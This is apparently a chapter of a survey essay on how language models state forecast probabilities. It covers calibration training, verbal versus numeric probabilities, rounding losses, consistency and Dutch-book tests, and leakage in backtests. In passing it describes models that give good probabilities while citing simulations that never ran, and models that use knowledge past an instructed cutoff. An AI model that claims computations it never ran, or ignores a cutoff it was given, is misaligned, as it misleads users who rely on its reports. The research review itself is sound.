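| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
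| Right answers and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, as the formula predicts. The size of the effect was less predictable, as the same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

Models became most overconfident when training rewarded only right answers. This reward ignores the stated confidence, so a model loses nothing by claiming 100% every time. A reward that combined correctness with the Brier score produced well-calibrated confidence on the math problems whose results the researchers plot in detail. The trend was similar for other questions and models, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers.

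The combined reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. A quiz could apply those penalties with a threshold t picked at random, counting an answer only if the model's confidence c is above t. If t has probability density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, a right answer earns an average of 1 − (1 − c)² points and a wrong one −c², the same as the combined rewards. Without knowing the threshold, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual confidence. Tan and colleagues prove a more general version of this equivalence.

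### Why the questions have to resolve

All of these calibration rewards require the developer to know whether the answer was right. Tan and colleagues used math problems and factual questions, which have fixed answers. For the railway, the developer would have to wait up to 48 months for a single outcome.

Past events have known outcomes, but those outcomes may be in the model's training data. The model could then score well by reproducing them, which would not help it forecast outcomes for a line that nobody has built. Questions that resolve within a few weeks avoid this problem and supply many outcomes quickly. But a model that learns to forecast next month's prices accurately may still be overconfident about construction projects, where delays build up over years.

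A developer could instead ask a judge model to grade unresolved forecasts, but that would reintroduce any bias the judge has toward confidence and detail. The adjusted reward model that Leng and colleagues used has a related weakness, because it learns to favor high confidence on answers that raters preferred, whether or not those answers were right. Raters' preferences are probably a good guide to correctness on math problems, but on a railway forecast they may mostly reflect which answer looked more thorough.

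Even with many resolved questions, the Brier score depends only on the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. A model could learn to give excellent probabilities and still attribute them to simulations that never ran, because removing a false claim about simulating 10,000 schedules would not change its score.

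## When explicit numbers improve a forecast

A guessed number can still be worth stating, because someone who knows better can correct it. Suppose the user shows the railway forecast to an engineer who worked on a nearby line. The language model guessed 14 months for land purchase, and she replies that it took 31 months on her line. With that one change, the simulation's average rises from 44.6 to 61.6 months, and the chance of opening within 48 months falls from 63.3% to about 9%. If the model had written only that land purchase "may take some time", she would have had no estimate to correct.

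People can also score a stated probability against what happens. If a model rates 100 on-time openings as "likely" and 55 of them happen, nobody can measure how wrong it was. If it had given each of them a 75% chance, it would clearly have been overconfident, because about 75 should have happened.

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

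People who prefer words to numbers in forecasts usually cite the risk of spurious rigor. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". That objection is fair for 63.3% but weaker for "about 30%", a figure from which Kennedy would have learned what the Joint Chiefs believed.

### What words leave open

Vague words also give a forecaster room to mislead. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, told volunteers the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Each volunteer wrote two messages, one with a number and one with a phrase such as "it is probable", and chose one to send to a second person, who guessed the chance. Volunteers who earned more when the guess was accurate chose words 14% of the time. Those who earned more when the guess was high, or when it was low, chose words 25 percentage points more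 often. In a second experiment, academic researchers described a study's result to government policymakers, and the corresponding increase in the use of words was 29 points.

Most senders wouldn't write a false number. Even when they gained from misleading, 76% of their numbers were no more than three points off in the profitable direction. They misled more with words. Thaler and colleagues compared the two by using other participants' views of what each phrase means. Among senders who preferred words, the gap between those who wanted a high guess and those who wanted a low one was 10.5 points wider in their phrases than in their numbers. The people guessing didn't discount the messages enough, even when they knew how the sender earned money.

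Senders used ranges much as they used words. Some chose between giving a number and giving a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent", and having a reason to mislead made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. If the true chance is 57%, that range is accurate but suggests a higher chance. Unlike these ranges, the railway's 10th to 90th percentile range comes with a probability that people can test against outcomes.

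Thaler and colleagues think people slant words more than numbers because a false number feels like a lie. A language model may not share that reluctance, so the better reason to prefer numbers from a model is that people can check them later.

Models and people give the same probability words different meanings. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) had 19 models rate 11 expressions from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave "possible" an average of 51, compared with 37 for people. People's values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. A patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a smaller risk than the number the model would have given.

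The researchers also gave each model a number, had it pick a word for that number, and then asked it separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was off by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Four smaller models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a percentage by about 2.5 points on average, so a rounded figure such as "about 60%" preserves a forecast more accurately than a word does, even when the same model chooses and interprets the word.

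This test used single words without context, and the studies of people are old, so the exact gaps may differ in a real conversation.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of world events between 2011 and 2015, such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores.

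Seven bins roughly match a set of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Three match low, moderate and high confidence, and two match saying only whether something will probably happen. The table shows how much the average score worsened.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
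| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Moving that forecast to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is about fifty times worse but still very good. The median loss for superforecasters with seven bins was smaller, at 10.2%.

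Rounding also reduced accuracy for less extreme forecasts. The railway's 63.3% would fall in the bin from 57 to 71%, where rounding made scores 7.0% worse on average for superforecasters and 2.3% worse for all forecasters together. Across all forecasters, the typical score improved slightly when rounding made their most extreme forecasts more moderate, presumably because some of them had been too sure.

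Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins that caused no detectable loss of accuracy from rounding. For the average superforecaster, it was about 11 bins, each nine percentage points wide. Their regression implies about four for an ordinary forecaster. These estimates are cautious, because a longer record might reveal losses from finer rounding too. But a forecaster who uses tenths of a percentage point chooses among 1,001 values, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone can tell so many apart. The volunteers seem to have known this, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

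The study therefore gives good reason to write "60%" instead of "likely", and to let skilled forecasters write "65%". It provides little evidence about railway forecasts, because participants made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed.

### Whether this holds for models

The best forecasting systems now do about as well as skilled people on short-term questions, so their probabilities presumably contain information that coarse rounding would remove. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points per question.

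The result depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. A user who asks one chatbot about a railway therefore gets a weaker forecast than the team that tied with the professionals would give.

Another comparison is disputed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is based on a leaderboard that the institute runs. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

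Forecasters can reach the same average score in different ways, so equal scores don't show that models can support 11 bins. Extra digits can reflect random noise as well as information about which events will happen. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models on questions with known outcomes, using several scoring rules, and divided the improvement into three parts: less bias, more information, and less noise. Training on the Brier score helped most through information, while training on a logarithmic score reduced noise the most.

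### Stating a number for each step

Forecasting systems commonly have a model read all the evidence and then write a probability. Two systems from September 2026 make the model commit to numbers along the way. The ordinary methods they are compared with also end in a probability, so the comparisons show whether intermediate numbers help, not whether numbers are better than words.

The first system, *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), starts with a fixed collection of evidence and a prior. The prior comes from past data if there are any and otherwise from the model. The model then reads one piece of evidence at a time and labels how strongly that piece supports or opposes each possible answer. It also names the underlying source, so that the program can keep only one piece per source. The program converts the labels into likelihoods using a fixed table and combines them with the prior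 by Bayes' rule.

In one part of the table, "strong support" means the evidence has an 85% chance of appearing if the answer is correct and a 15% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. One strong report would raise the railway's 37.5% prior for land purchase to 77%, and two from separate sources would raise it to 95%, before the program adjusts for reliability. The model can't easily choose its labels to reach a predetermined conclusion, because it isn't given the other evidence or the running total.

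The researchers supplied the 85% and 15%, so these are guessed inputs too. But the exact values hardly mattered in a test on 60 questions. Doubling the strength of the evidence, which in effect squares every likelihood ratio, raised the Brier score only from 0.206 to 0.214, and halving it raised the score to 0.217. Reading all the evidence at once gave 0.269.

Across five models, LEAP was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary method with the same evidence. It also raised the score used by the forecasting benchmark FutureX for every model. The Brier score improved clearly for GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.20 Fast and slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5, but was practically unchanged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and slightly worse for DeepSeek V3.2. Applying LEAP to evidence collected by four other agents improved the Brier score each time, though accuracy with one of them, DeerFlow, stayed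 at 35%.

Chen and colleagues argue that better calibration explains the disappointing Brier scores for Gemini and DeepSeek, because LEAP spreads its probabilities more cautiously. But their calibration figures come from GPT-5.4-mini, whose Brier score improved, so the other two results remain unexplained.

Without the prior, LEAP did worse than the ordinary method on the 60 questions, on both the FutureX score and the Brier score. Giving the ordinary method the same prior closed more than a quarter of its Brier score gap with full LEAP. LEAP's gains were also not all in forecasting, because only 157 of the 347 questions in the main test were forecasts. The rest were about facts that a good enough search could find.

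### Starting from a measured quantity

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, AuditForecast, which is designed for yes-or-no questions such as whether a share will close above $100 on Friday. The model starts with data where it can. It picks a standard formula, looks up the inputs (here the current price and how much it tends to move) and runs code to get a base probability. It then looks for relevant news that the formula leaves out, and drops or merges items that overlap. Finally, it gives each remaining item an odds multiplier, which works like a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the base odds by each one.

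The researchers compared this with an ordinary agent that searches the web, thinks and answers, and with prices on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. The questions resolved in April and May 2026. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Model and market | Ordinary agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
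| Gemini 3 Flash, Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |

AuditForecast beat the ordinary agent in every row, but two of the three models did not beat the market on Kalshi even with it. The ordinary agent had already beaten the market in four rows, so AuditForecast's method is not the only reason its forecasts did. On Polymarket's sports questions, GPT-5.4 with AuditForecast scored 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

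On some questions, most of the benefit came from the measured inputs. For 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the multipliers improved this only to 0.094. Two specialised time-series models did worse, scoring 0.124.

When the researchers replaced the multiplication with a judgment in prose, the Brier score rose from 0.076 to 0.082. That test used only 37 questions, so it is weak evidence that the multiplication itself helps.

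After the stock questions resolved, a judge model compared GPT-5.4's multipliers with what had happened. It rated 73% of them correct in direction and 66% about right in size, and it found many more overstated than understated. Because the judge knew the outcomes, some multipliers may have looked better or worse than they were when GPT-5.4 chose them. Still, a developer can test whether shrinking the multipliers improves later forecasts, which would not be possible if the model had only discussed the news in prose.

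The railway forecast lacks the kind of data that made the share-price forecasts work, so a model has to guess its prior too. If the user could supply the completion times of 50 similar lines, the model could calculate a base rate from them and then adjust it for the landowners' objections.

### A forecast that contradicts its own calculation

Written numbers can also show that a forecast conflicts with the model's own reasoning. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes how an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 answered an October 2025 question about whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, but called the ratio "unstable across cycles". It gave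 a 25% chance of exceeding 1.3 million, and more than two million people voted.

Doubting the ratio was reasonable, but doubt alone should have moved the answer towards 50%, not far below it. If the estimate of 1.34 million had a standard deviation of 220,000, for example, the chance of passing 1.3 million would be about 58%. With the same spread, 25% would fit an estimate of about 1.15 million, barely more than the primary turnout, and the agent gave no reason to expect so few. A reader could have noticed this before the election. (The calculation deserves only modest credit, since it was too low by at least a third.)

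In another case, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution and cited a precedent, but gave adoption an 8% chance. The council adopted a resolution that way on November 17. FutureSearch calls this underconfidence, and the agent may well have had too little confidence in its analysis, but an 8% probability means high confidence that the resolution would fail.

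These cases come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. In a more familiar mistake from the same audit, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, and it lost about 5%. But the New York case shows that a cautious number can also be unjustified. Lowering a probability because the conclusion feels too bold is as unsupported as adding an extra decimal place.

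### How a forecaster earns precision

The Good Judgment volunteers worked under good conditions for learning, because their questions had clear answers and most resolved within months. Forecasters who could support more bins tended to have answered more questions, had an hour of training in probability, or worked in a team. Education and numeracy made almost no difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. Some of the apparent benefit of practice may be statistical, because a longer record makes small losses from rounding easier to detect.

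Models can get feedback of this kind through training on resolved questions. Their record also has to cover questions like the one at hand, because an average can hide what a forecaster is good at. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question in the first group and 5% to every question in the second is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of about 0.149. Foreseeing exactly which rare events will happen would take astonishing skill, but it would improve the average only to 0.125.

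To justify a precise probability for the railway, a model would need a record of forecasts for comparable lines, made before those lines opened, with scores that get worse when the probabilities are rounded. A few hundred such forecasts might justify writing 65% instead of "about 60%". There may never be enough comparable railways to distinguish even 63.3% from 65%, let alone to justify the decimal.

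## How to test whether a forecast's precision is supported

The user with the railway forecast has no record of comparable forecasts to check it against, but can use a few more minutes with the same model to test whether the decimal place in 63.3%, or even the second digit, is supported.

The user can ask the model where each input came from. If the model names a report as the source of the 14 months for land purchase, the user can check the report for the figure. If it calls 14 months "a typical assumption", the user knows the figure is a guess. The model generates these answers just as it generated the forecast, so a named source is weak evidence until somebody has checked it. Asking about inputs also won't reveal what the calculation leaves out, such as a change of route. And it can make a sound figure look bad, because the model may have learned the figure from a good source during training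 but be unable to name that source.

### Asking again

Suppose the user asks the original question in four new conversations and gets 52%, 71%, 58% and 66%. With the original 63.3%, the average is 62% and the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. The model could as easily have answered 55% or 69% the first time, so the forecast can be rounded to "about 60%" without losing any reliable information.

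The standard error of the five-answer average is 7.3 / √5, or about 3.3 points. Supporting one decimal place would require a standard error of about 0.05 points, which would take more than 20,000 conversations. Even then, the figure would be a precise estimate only of the model's average answer, as with the 100,000 invented residents.

Real forecasting systems can vary by similar amounts. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a system that uses a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search for news, summarise it and take the median of five forecasts. Running the system twice with different random seeds changed the probability by an average of six points and flipped 12% of the predictions, presumably from one side of 50% to the other. If the variation follows a bell curve, a six-point average difference between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 5.3 points for each run, even though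 each run's result was a median of five forecasts.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) ran the same model forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses and found close agreement between repeats. Differences between survey responses accounted for about 96% of the variance, and differences between repeats accounted for the other 4%. But the 4% share depends on how much the cases differ. If a model's probabilities for different railways had a standard deviation of 20 points, a 4% share would still mean a standard deviation of about 4 points between repeats.

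A wide spread among the answers is a good reason to report fewer digits. Answers that agree closely may still all depend on the same wrong guess, so their agreement is not enough to justify keeping the digits.

A wide spread of answers can also mislead. If one answer is 89% and the rest are near 60%, the model may have written a program with overlapping stages for that run. The user will learn more by reading that program than by averaging its result with the others. A model that searches the web may also change its answer because the news has changed, as a good forecaster should.

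### Changing the wording or the deadline

Rewording a question can reveal variation in a model's forecasts that repeating it doesn't. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several versions of 104 forecasting questions, such as whether the Cavendish banana's share of global banana exports would fall below 50% by 2035. GPT-4's highest and lowest answers differed by more than 20 points on 12.5% of the questions, and GPT-3.5's on 30.8%. They also asked the identical question four times and found that randomness could explain less than a fifth of these large gaps.

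Rewording the question is likely to cause a false alarm if the new wording changes the meaning. "Will the line open within 48 months?" and "Will trains be running within 48 months?" can have different answers because a company runs test trains before a line opens. The test also can't detect a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

Changing the deadline is a stricter test, because a later deadline can't make opening in time less likely. The railway's simulation, with a mean of 44.6 months and a standard deviation of 10, also implies specific answers of 19% for opening within 36 months and 94% for opening within 60.

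Suppose the model instead gives 50% and 70% in two new conversations. The answers rise with the deadline, as they should, but they don't fit the simulation. A bell curve that fit them would be so wide that the line had a one-in-five chance of opening before work began. This shows that the answers have no common basis, but it doesn't prove that the original simulation never ran, because the model may have written a different program each time.

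In 2024, the Center for AI Safety released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine, which used GPT-4o. One user asked it how likely Iran was to possess a nuclear weapon before each of several years, spaced a decade apart. The probability stayed level between some decades and fell at 2090. When the user asked about 2030 five times, the answers ranged from 30 to 33%, but for 2090 they ranged from 30 to 60%. The averages rose from 31% for 2030 to 40% for 2090, as they should, so the fall at 2090 may have been noise. Noise that large is a reason to round the forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the bot consistently gave lower probabilities for longer deadlines.

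Fluri and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the median of several answers. They asked for forecasts of quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, in each of five years from 2025 to 2040. GPT-4's forecasts departed substantially from the only possible order on 16% of the 50 questions, and GPT-3.5's on 42%. Forecasts can pass this test and still be badly wrong, for example if they put every railway's opening ten months too early.

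### Betting against the model

The user can also ask, in a new conversation, for the chance that the line will not open within 48 months. Suppose the model gives 45%. Somebody who treats the two probabilities as prices can charge 63.3 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the line opens in time, and 45 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller takes in $1.083 and pays out $1 either way, for a profit of 8.3 cents. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 100%, buying both bets would have guaranteed a profit instead.

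The seller doesn't need to know anything about railways, and the profit can't be used to tell which probability is wrong. Answers of 63.3% and 36.7% would pass the test, as would 1% and 99%.

The two answers can fail to add up to 100% without contradicting each other. If the second question asks whether the line will "open late", they can properly add up to less, because the company might abandon the line. The 8.3-point excess could also be random, because the sum has a standard deviation of about 10 points if each answer has one of 7.3. Averaging five answers to each question would reduce the sum's standard deviation to about 4.6 points, making it easier to tell a contradiction from random variation.

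The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to test 15 models on stock returns. They showed each model a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. The ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate conversation, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of bets.

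In one case, a model gave the two middle return ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%. Those add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% to a return in either range. At these probabilities, buying a $1 bet on each range and selling a $1 bet on the combination guarantees a profit of 3.34 cents, or 1.1 cents per dollar across the three bets.

This measure helps decide how many digits to keep. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit per dollar equals the smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities consistent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the railway example, the profit is 4.15 cents per dollar, and moving both answers by 4.15 points gives 59.15% and 40.85%, which add up to 100%. Because the answers need to move by several points to be consistent, reporting them to a decimal place is not supported.

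Among the 15 models, GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent, with an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar. Some of its probabilities would therefore have to change by about 0.2 percentage points to be consistent, although the researchers had asked for answers to a hundredth of a point. The least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, was off by about 20 points.

Averaging repeated answers helped GPT-OSS-120B only slightly, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Yet many of the sets of answers contained at least one that had to be wrong, which is good evidence against treating agreement between runs as accuracy.

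Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% and mentioning that the user had drunk coffee that morning each significantly increased the guaranteed profit, and some remarks increased it about tenfold. The railway's user could mention a battery level and check whether the 63.3% changes. A remark such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" is a less clean test, because the user might have a good reason to be optimistic.

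Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions. It's therefore important to ask for the probability of the opposite event in a new conversation, because in the original one the model can subtract 63.3 from 100.

The test doesn't require an outcome, so it can be used for a line that won't open for years. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years away, the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, about four times the next-day figure.

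Forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, as they would be if someone were certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. The more consistent of the 15 models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100.

Some consistency tests are better guides to accuracy than others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared ten of them, using questions from forecasting sites and questions written from news articles. They counted a contradiction as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the opposite-event test on 58% of the forecasting-site questions and 52% of the news questions.

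Checking whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite are consistent is the easiest test for a reader to run, but it is a poor guide to which model forecasts best. On the forecasting-site questions, less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.60. On the news questions, the correlation was −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

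A test of conditional probabilities did much better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. For the railway, the user would ask how likely the company is to own all the land within 20 months, and how likely the line is to open in time if it does. If the answers are 80% and 70%, the chance of both must be 56%, and the user can check whether the model gives that figure in a third conversation.

Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. But general ability probably doesn't explain the whole result, because errors on a broad knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38.

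### Replacing the data or the date

A researcher can also test a forecasting system by changing the evidence. Suppose the railway's user has now found the lengths and completion times of 50 earlier lines, and the model cites this table in a new forecast. The researcher can shuffle the completion times so that each is paired with another line's length, then ask for the forecast again. If the model was using length to predict time, its range should get wider. If the forecast doesn't change, the model probably wasn't using the table that way.

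This test can't detect a model that uses data wrongly, since a program that reads months as weeks will still respond to the shuffling. The test can also give a false alarm if length barely affects completion time in the real table, because shuffling should then change the result very little. It is also unfair to expect the model to detect a replacement that looks genuine, such as Aggarwal's market panels from the wrong date.

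A test that adds a document also needs a control, because any relevant text may move a forecast. *The Corroboration Illusion* measured how far planted news articles shifted its forecasters' answers. It also gave the forecasters five balanced articles on each question and subtracted the effect of those articles from that of the planted ones.

Changing the date in a prompt tests whether a model's success on past events is a reliable guide to how well it will forecast future ones. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia gave models the US interest rate, economic growth and inflation on a real date, such as May 15, 2005, and asked them to forecast one of these figures a year ahead. Apart from the figures supplied, the models were told to use no knowledge of anything after May 15, 2002. A second prompt gave the same figures and cutoff but set the date to February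 15, 2030. A model that followed the instructions would have the same information both times, so its forecasts should have the same distribution.

Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test for all three economic figures. The researchers used 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each version of each prompt, so chance is very unlikely to explain the failures. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the 2020 pandemic. Given the November 2008 figures, all three models gave lower forecasts under the real date, mostly because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. Given the May 2021 figures, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified a recovery from the pandemic.

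The written explanations didn't always reveal the problem. For November 2008, DeepSeek's explanations often cited only the figures to justify rating recession a bigger danger than inflation. When the same figures were dated 2030, it rated inflation the bigger danger.

In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff up to the date of the forecast, so the models could use everything known at the time. This test can also detect a subtler problem. A model knows the background to 2008 in detail, including policies and public debates, but will lack that kind of background for periods after its training. Its accuracy on past periods may therefore overstate how well it will forecast later ones, even if it never uses later events. All three models failed this test too. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as of August 2008, Qwen referred to the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008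 and early 2009".

A model can fail this test without leaked knowledge if it reacts to the date itself. Qwen's growth forecasts changed with the time of year, so its August and February forecasts could differ for that reason alone. The researchers repeated the comparison using the matching month in 2030, and a significant gap remained. They also compared various future dates with each other and mostly found much smaller differences. Passing the test wouldn't prove that a model is free of leaks, because the model might use later knowledge under both dates. The three models answer without extended reasoning, and newer ones may follow the cutoff better.

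### Scoring questions with known answers

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the most direct way to find probabilities that are too high or ranges that are too narrow, as in the coverage tests of percentile ranges. The safest method is to collect forecasts now and wait for the outcomes. Because this is slow, researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened as if it didn't know the results.

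*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways for answers to leak into a backtest, including one that requires no knowledge of later events. Suppose an evaluator in December 2026 collects questions with known answers, including whether a certain railway will open before 2030. The answer can be known by then only if the railway has opened or the company has abandoned it, so a model that knows when the test is taking place can infer that the answer is probably yes. In one data set of questions resolved by January 2024, at least 3.8% were of this kind, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

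Writing the questions afterwards from news reports gives a different clue to the answers. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. The study found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that data set, so a high score on it is little evidence of forecasting ability.

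Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. With the results limited to dates before December 2018, a search for "wuhan" prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. Every page may have been dated correctly, but the search engine's ranking reflected that later fame. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

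A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and it normally responded that it didn't know when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When a prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, November 15. The date might have been a guess rather than something in its training data, since newspapers in October had already discussed a November visit.

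Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that this fails because models can't reliably judge when they learned something. It proposes a system that checks the date of each claim in a draft forecast and rewrites the forecast if a claim dates from after the cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* concentrates on leaks through search. Its system filters search results by date, has a language model look for leaks in what remains, limits its other tools to data from before the cutoff, and blocks the websites that settle the questions. None of these four defenses can remove knowledge the model gained in training.

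*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead tries to estimate how much leakage improves a score, so that an evaluator can subtract it. The method compares errors on questions that resolved before and after the training cutoff, adjusting for each question's difficulty, which can be measured using the forecasts people made at the time. The gap between the two groups isn't all leakage, though, because a model's legitimate knowledge also goes out of date, and its errors may grow after the cutoff even without leakage.

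Even a clean test can wrongly count against a forecaster if the evaluator looks only at calibration. The *Pitfalls* study describes a hypothetical set of 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster's forecasts are more useful but look worse calibrated, because 20% of the favorites win, rather than 10%, and none of the others do. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster higher, with a total penalty of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the first.

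### When a test becomes a target

A developer can train a model to pass any published test. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) raises this objection to software that screens scientific papers. Nobody can observe a paper's quality directly, so the software checks for signs of it, such as whether a result survives changes to the analysis. Once reviewers reward a sign, authors have a reason to improve it and neglect whatever it doesn't measure. Hullman argues that no screening system based on such signs can prevent this.

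Hullman separates checking that a paper is what it claims to be from judging how good it is. Tracing the railway forecast's 63.3% to a saved run is a check of the first kind. Treating agreement between repeated answers as evidence that 63.3% is right would be a judgment of the second kind, which the agreement can't support. She also warns against reading the share of analyses that agree as the probability that a result is true. If nine out of ten railway programs give a better than even chance of opening in time, that doesn't make it 90% likely that the chance is better than even, because nobody drew the ten programs at random from all the reasonable ones.

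A model can improve on a consistency test without forecasting any better. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, large contradictions between its forecasts for opposite events fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but large gaps between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent. This improved its results on the tests used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its results on other consistency tests or its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can pass the tests for opposite events and rewording by answering 50% to every question.

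Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal. This could make a model's probabilities more consistent with one another, which would help anyone who relies on several of them at once. But the model might then pass the betting test because of this training, so a pass would be weaker evidence that its probabilities reflect an understanding of the subject. The repeat test is even easier to defeat, since a developer could store the model's first answer and return it every time.

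A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If a model's settled answers are 63.3% for opening in time and 45% for the opposite, at least one of them is wrong, however the developer trained the model. The objection therefore applies mainly to treating a pass as a mark of quality. Hullman asks developers of automated checks to state what each one measures, what it misses, how people might exploit it and how reviewers might misread it, but she doesn't want to ban the checks.

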